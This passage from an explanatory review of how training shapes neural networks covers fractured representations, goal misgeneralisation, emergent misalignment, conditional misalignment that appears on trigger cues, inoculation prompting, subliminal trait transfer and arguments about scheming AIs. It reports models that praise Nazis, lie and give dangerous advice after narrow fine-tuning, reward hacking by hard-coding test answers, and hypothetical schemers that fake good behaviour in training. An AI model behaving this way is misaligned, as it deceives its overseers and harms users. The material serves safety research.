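Human selection is a particularly serious confounder because it rewarded almost the same property that the weight test measures. Visitors chose among randomly altered versions of a network, so a network whose alterations produced good pictures was more likely to have descendants. Kumar and colleagues point out that this kind of search favours networks that are easy to adapt. The copy's training did not reward it for producing good pictures when its weights were altered.

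In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce Picbreeder images, without human guidance. The resulting networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals, which had evolved without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, though a larger network isn't necessarily more disordered.

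Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the images instead of people, to separate open-ended search from human judgement. In runs of 2,000 sessions each, the models with default settings often published dozens of minor variations of the same form, whereas people tended to make bigger changes. Examining the networks from these runs could show whether open-ended search produces orderly hidden units without human selection, but Earle and colleagues analysed only the pictures and their ancestry.

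The architecture also affects the result. The layered network can contain the evolved solution, but it also has many connections that the evolved network does not use, and training starts with random weights on all of them. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original, sparse wiring from random weights, all three runs got stuck before the network could draw the skull. Do and colleagues had more success with the layered version. They kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode the evolved wiring, randomised the rest and trained with Adam. With suitable settings, some hidden units became symmetric, but training never recovered the full organisation of the original.

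They also found a way to get more orderly units without knowing the evolved wiring. They trained a dense network, then repeatedly removed one unit from each pair in the same layer with very similar activity and trained the network further. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units were clearly more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on their test, while this method always scored above zero. The score also rose with better optimisers, which reached a lower training loss, so it may partly reflect how well each network drew the object.

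The score also depended strongly on depth. It peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks. Do and colleagues can estimate the best depth from how well the picture compresses, but only to within six layers, twice the range over which they tested the peak.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They argue that at the best width and depth, almost every solution with low loss is well organised, so any training method must find one. But by their own formula, the share of well-organised solutions there is at most about 1.6 in a billion for a picture built from seven parts with two inputs each.

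Gradient descent does not always split a shared concept. In the routing experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD starting from small weights produced one representation that served all the input–output pairings. The skull copy started from weights of ordinary size. Kumar and colleagues list regularisation among the changes that might reduce the disorder, and they say their results do not imply that every use of SGD leads to it.

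### Rewarding compressible activity

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if the loss rewards them. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-authored both this paper and the original skull study. The method adds a second network, called a unified factored organiser (UFO). It is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Here the input is the main network's hidden activity, and the narrow layer has two or four units.

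The main network minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

so it has to do its task with hidden activity that the autoencoder can compress. Before reconstruction, the method rescales each unit's activity to mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise the main network could reduce the reconstruction error just by making its activity smaller. The autoencoder trains only on the parts of the activity that it already reconstructs best, for example the best 10%. If it trained on everything, it could adapt to irregular activity, and the main network would have less reason to become regular.

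One version compresses a single unit's activity across many inputs, and the other compresses a whole layer's activity on a single input. Sheppard and colleagues used both versions to train networks with the layered form of the evolved architecture on the Picbreeder butterfly. In successful runs, the hidden units were more symmetric and followed the butterfly's shape more closely than with ordinary training.

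The results depended on the random seed, and poor settings led to bad copies of the image. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the network without the autoencoder, so their outputs were not quite the same. The version that compresses single units also produced many near-duplicate units, which are regular but redundant, and redundancy is part of what "fractured" means.

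Sheppard and colleagues used grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in modular arithmetic, to measure an effect on generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. Modulo 97, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. The table shows the median number of updates, over eight seeds, until the transformer got at least 99% of the other half right. All eight runs reached this accuracy unless otherwise marked in the table.

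| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no autoencoder) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs) |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |

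Compressing attention weights, which the image networks do not have, gave the largest reductions, about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it. Compressing hidden units, as in the butterfly experiment, gave a two- to threefold reduction with weight decay.

Part of the benefit came from having a narrow layer. An autoencoder with fixed random weights, applied to a layer's attention weights, cut the number of updates from 98,000 to 33,000. The update counts also leave out the autoencoder's extra computation. Sheppard and colleagues tuned their method by trial and error but compared it with only one strength of weight decay, so the 12-fold figure might be smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

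Kumar and colleagues had speculated that Picbreeder's winding, open-ended search was a main reason for its orderly networks. The butterfly experiment shows that gradient descent toward a fixed target can also produce more regular hidden units if the loss rewards regularity. The ordinary loss depends only on outputs, so it does not directly reward internal order. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) similarly argues that training usually finds patchwork solutions first and that there is little pressure to unify them once predictions are good enough.

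The grokking experiment is evidence that rewarding compressible activity can speed up generalisation on a task with a very regular solution. It does not show that fractured representations caused the delay, because Sheppard and colleagues did not measure fracture in the transformers, and because a network that has only memorised the training problems differs from a generalising one in its outputs, not just in its internal representations.

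### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole image to everything a language model can do, but the analogy leaves out an important difference. The skull network is trained on every pixel of one symmetric object, so a unified solution gains nothing in training accuracy. A language model is trained on many examples of the same regularity, such as addition, and has to handle new ones, so reusing one mechanism may be the easier way to lower the loss.

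Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, four, or even trillions to see whether it eventually learns a shared representation. Do and colleagues trained a single network on three pictures and found that the orderly units disappeared, even when they used their pruning method. But the three pictures may have little in common, so this result does not show what would happen with many skulls.

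The best-known evidence from language models comes from GPT-3, released in 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave a wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. Kumar and colleagues took this as a sign that it used different mechanisms to count different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they argue that correct answers alone cannot show whether it uses one mechanism to count everything or just has enough separate mechanisms to cover both cases.

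Sheppard and colleagues' newer examples have other possible explanations. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but could not do the same with the words of a sentence. The two tasks differ slightly because a sentence, unlike a list of numbers, has grammar. They also cite a 2026 study by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. This shows that inconsistent behaviour persisted after GPT-3, but it does not reveal the internal cause.

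Studies of activity in hidden layers give mixed evidence. Sheppard and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Goodfire and others that found simple geometric structures in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. They suggest that models may represent topics with plenty of training data in an orderly way and rarer topics in a fractured way, but nobody has tested this directly.

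*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) examined features that interpretability tools extract from models. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. This resembles fracture and entanglement, but the tools may cause some of the spread, since sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds have found different features in the same model.

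### When internal order matters

If two networks give the same output on every possible input, their internal organisation makes no difference to someone who only uses them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) therefore argues that the problem arises under interventions, to which two representations that agree on all observed data can respond differently. Further training is one such intervention.

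The two networks that compute |x| will compute different functions if gradient descent trains all their weights on one new example, which requires the output 1.5 at x = 1. In network A, the same unit handles both positive and negative x, so the output at x = −1 also rises to 1.5. In network B, the unit for negative x is off at x = 1 and receives no gradient, so the output at x = −1 stays at 1. The tangent kernel between the two inputs is 2 in A and 0 in B.

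A's response is better if the new rule is also symmetric. If only the right side should change, B's is better, because A's makes the left side wrong. A shared mechanism helps later learning only when the new task has the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues expect many important tasks to have it, and argue that fracture harms generalisation, creativity and continual learning. But they measured only how the pictures responded to changes in the weights, and did not train the two skull networks on anything new. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley on whether unified factored representations resist forgetting, which would be a more direct test.

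Some evidence from language models suggests that internal separation has practical effects. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied six models that differed in how strongly they separated two domains of knowledge, and used three methods to make each model forget one domain. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the strongest separation lost about four times less in the other domain with two of the methods, and 1.3 times less with the third.

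This experiment changed the models while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed, so it is good evidence that entanglement can make a model harder to edit. It measured losses relative to each model's starting point, which accounts for differences in initial performance but does not make the outputs identical. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, also found that a measure of entanglement reliably indicates when a language model depends on harmful shortcuts. A shortcut changes what a model does on some inputs, so in that case the outputs differ as well as the internal representations.

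## Why the training objective does not fix behaviour on new inputs

Lowering the loss favours certain behaviour on the training inputs, but it does not determine how the network behaves on other inputs, so it also does not determine any goal that people might attribute to the network. Developers can forecast a language model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and computing budget, but Biderman and colleagues point out that it is still hard to extend such forecasts to biases and safety-relevant behaviour.

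### Underspecification

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a problem they called underspecification, in which a training recipe can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. In one test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 76%, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points between copies. On pixelated versions, the standard deviation was more than 2 points. As with the digits and the added pixel, only inputs from outside the training distribution could reveal the difference.

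### Goal misgeneralisation

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can leave a whole strategy underspecified. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. The network received a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

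In one experiment, a network was trained on video-game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned exactly the same reward, so the objective could not distinguish the two goals. On new levels, the network's skills carried over but the intended goal of reaching the coin did not, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in even a few percent of the training levels made this failure less common.

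In another of their games, the network was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the network collected far more than it could use.

"Goal" here describes the network's behaviour. A network that follows many separate rules for moving right would behave like one that internally represents the end of the level, and both would earn the same reward in training.

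### Reward and goals

In reinforcement learning, a network acts and then receives a reward. A simple rule for updating its weights is

θ ← θ + ηR∇ln p(a),

where p(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed. A reward of 10 makes the step ten times as long as a reward of 1. The rule says nothing about why the programmers gave the reward. In CoinRun's training levels, every update would have been the same if the points had been for reaching the end.

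Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not the optimisation target. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but the trained system need not value reward or even represent it. Suppose a robot receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever helps it find and carry rubbish. If the robot later learns that pressing a button also produces the reward, its training so far gives it no particular tendency to press the button.

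The writer Gwern argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, an objection reported in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum. The clearest cases are systems that act by predicting the reward of each possible action and searching for the highest prediction. A network trained with the rule above has no built-in component for predicting reward, although training might produce one.

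A network trained to get high reward need not aim at reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level always accompanied reward during training.

Language models pose a harder problem for Turner's view. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that maximise it. They may therefore already contain computations about how to get reward, and the update rule would strengthen those computations whenever they led to reward.

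Turner's argument shows that reward is not a system's goal by definition. Whether a particular system comes to pursue reward is an empirical question, and evidence of "reward hacking" does not settle it. A model that passes a programming test by hard-coding the expected answers has found an unintended way to earn reward, but it would do the same if it had only learned to make tests pass.

### Emergent misalignment

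In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Its misconduct included praising Nazis, lying about factual questions and giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Broad misconduct that results from narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

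To measure misalignment, researchers typically ask the model a few open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and have another language model grade the answers. Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets also causes misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

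Training a model on harmless answers can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular tastes.

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

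Zhang and colleagues also looked for better-behaved solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different step-size schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The largest difference in behaviour between such pairs became small as they added evaluation questions, so they found no clear example of a better-behaved solution. But they tested only one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training procedure.

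The model's earlier training matters too. On 1,414 everyday questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 between the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned models and those of the pre-trained model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the hidden activity for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions. The tangent kernel describes this kind of spillover for a single small step.

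Two inputs that look unrelated to a person may have similar representations in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) therefore uses this similarity to examine whether the generalisation is really "emergent" given how the base model represents the inputs.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. They also warn that common evaluations can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

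Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B but found that some claims about reversing it were fragile. They trained the model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

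### Misalignment that depends on context

Adding harmless data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

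They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the standard questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no instruction | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, no instruction | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
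| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another test, models were trained on insecure code and then on helpful conversations. Even after 10,000 helpful examples, models that looked aligned on the standard questions could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Training on the helpful examples lowers the loss by changing the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation. It does little directly to change how the model responds to prompts that resemble the insecure-code data, and a model that behaves differently in the two contexts fits both parts of the mixture.

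### Inoculation prompting

The same training answers can have different effects if the prompts change. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English if the instruction was absent, and still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

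Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to show an unwanted trait during training so that it shows less of that trait later. In three settings that normally cause emergent misalignment, models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without it. They still showed the narrow behaviour from the training data, such as writing insecure code.

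Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. A model with two weights shows how this could work. Let the strength of a trait be

u + vs,

where s is 1 with the instruction and 0 without it. The training target is 1, and u starts at 0. Without an instruction, training raises u to 1. Now suppose every example includes an instruction that already produces most of the trait, so v starts at 0.9. The remaining error is only 0.1. Gradient descent with squared error divides the correction equally between the two weights, so u ends at 0.05. When the instruction is absent, the strength of the trait is 1 after the first kind of training and 0.05 after the second.

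In this model, an instruction that does not already produce the trait works less well. If v starts at 0, u ends at 0.5. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but not mentioning insecure code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact, so the model's existing associations with the words seem to matter.

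The method also has a weakness. In the two-weight model, the trait returns at full strength when s is 1. Dubiński and colleagues found that, after training, inoculation instructions can trigger misalignment, and so can harmless instructions of similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

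### Subliminal learning

Training data can also pass on a trait that no reader would notice in the data. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model with some trait generates unrelated data, and a student model trained on that data acquires the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of responses, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

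Part of the explanation is a short calculation. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's own training has changed its weights by Δ. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on some input x, with half the squared difference as the loss. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ, so one gradient step changes the student's weights by

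ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

The inner product of this step with Δ is

η‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which is never negative. To first order, then, imitating the teacher on any input moves the student partly in the direction the teacher moved, or at worst at right angles to it. The input need not have anything to do with the teacher's training.

If Δ came from one small gradient step on the teacher's task, then Δ = −ε∇L, where L is the teacher's training loss, and the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖J(x)Δ‖². The student's loss on the teacher's task therefore falls or stays the same, even though the student is never trained on that task.

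In a small example, a teacher network and a student network each have one hidden unit, wx, a main output, awx, and a spare output, bwx. All three weights start at 1 in both networks. The teacher is trained to give a main output of 2 for input 1. One step with η = 0.1 raises its w and a to 1.1 and leaves b unchanged. The student is then trained to imitate only the teacher's spare output, and only on the input −3. One step with η = 0.01 raises its w and b to 1.009. As a result, its main output for input 1 rises from 1 to 1.009, towards the teacher's target of 2.

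Suppose instead that the student starts with b = −1. Its spare output on −3 is 3, while the teacher's is −3.3. The first step now lowers w to 0.811, so the main output moves away from the target. In general, if the student has its own derivative matrix J′, the inner product of Δ with the part of the student's step that comes from Δ is η(J′Δ) · (JΔ), which can be negative. The step also includes a correction for the initial difference between the two networks, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

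### Tests on handwritten digits

A direct test uses two small image networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, but its last layer has a few spare outputs that play no part in its training. The student learns only to match those spare outputs on images of random noise. In the version by Li and colleagues, a student that started with the same weights as the teacher then classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. A student that started with different weights classified 9.52% correctly, about what guessing would give.

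Training only the hidden layer gave 73.11%, while training only the last layer's weights for the spare outputs gave 8.37%. This fits the small example, where the change passed from one output to the other through the shared weight w.

The calculation covers only the first step, so *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracked the gradients throughout training in 100 runs. The gradients for imitation and for classifying digits pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of steps, but the agreement was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Removing the shared component at each step reduced the student's average accuracy from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student still matched the spare outputs about as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small overlap caused the transfer.

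The approximation gets worse as the teacher's weights move farther from their starting values. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher's weight change grew.

The relevant part of Δ must also affect the student's outputs, since J(x)Δ can be zero. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to imitate only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. A small perceptron student made 41% as many of these confusions as its teacher, whereas convolutional students made almost none.

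### Is a shared start necessary for language models?

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for a first step towards the teacher, but it does not rule out transfer without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with an added preference for an animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from models without the added preference. The table gives their results for the small Pythia models.

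| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In this test, transfer therefore occurred without shared starting weights, but it was usually much weaker. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing starting weights but not training data gave no advantage over sharing neither.

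The numbers themselves may carry part of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Other evidence points to accidental connections in the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened transfer.

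Language models and digit classifiers may also acquire traits in different ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes transfer in language models to a steering vector, a direction that shifts the model's hidden activity towards the trait. In the digit classifier, changing only the biases was not enough for transfer, although biases can add such a shift.

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank addition to each. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system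 prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13.0% with an empty prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights of a Pythia model with plain SGD, which needed a much larger step size than Adam. LoRA is therefore not always necessary for transfer, but Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect can be fragile still holds.

### Do many bad goals make a bad goal likely?

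Many goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and some people conclude that a trained system will probably have a bad one. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines this argument. It defines a schemer as an AI system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system this reason to behave well, so a very wide range of goals would fit the training data. Carlsmith made the looser argument that so many goals could lead to scheming that it deserves serious probability, without treating them all as equally likely. He estimated the probability at about 25% for advanced systems trained with standard methods.

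Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting provides no evidence of this kind. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on the test data than succeed on both. Networks generalise anyway, so the number of bad solutions alone is weak evidence about which one training will find. They also rejected the idea that a network is a general-purpose planner with a separate slot that training fills with one of many possible goals.

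Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or weight settings that implement each function, counting simple ones more heavily. That approach can explain why networks generalise, but it does not settle whether scheming is simple.

What matters is the probability P(s) that training ends at solution s. Among solutions that fit the data, the probability of a bad one is

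Σ P(s) over the bad solutions / Σ P(s) over all of them.

Suppose one good solution and 999 bad ones fit the training data. If all are equally likely, the chance of a bad one is 99.9%. If a solution's probability halves with every extra bit of complexity, and the good solution takes 10 bits while each bad one takes 30, the chance of a bad one falls to about 0.1%. If these lengths are swapped, a bad one is almost certain.

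Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a counting argument needs a claim about which solutions training favours. But neural networks' success on ordinary test data does not show that training favours solutions that behave as intended on unfamiliar kinds of input. The CoinRun network could do well on new levels as long as the coin stayed at the end, and a schemer would by definition do well on tests that resemble its training. The evidence for the volume hypothesis has the same limit, because it mostly concerns test data from the training distribution.

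Experiments in which both kinds of solution fit the training data are more informative. In CoinRun, training favoured an unintended strategy, and slightly more varied levels made that strategy less common. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training favoured the broad solution over the narrow one, but the training examples were usually bad themselves, so the result does not show that good examples lead to bad goals. None of these experiments tests whether training favours scheming in a system that can plan far ahead.
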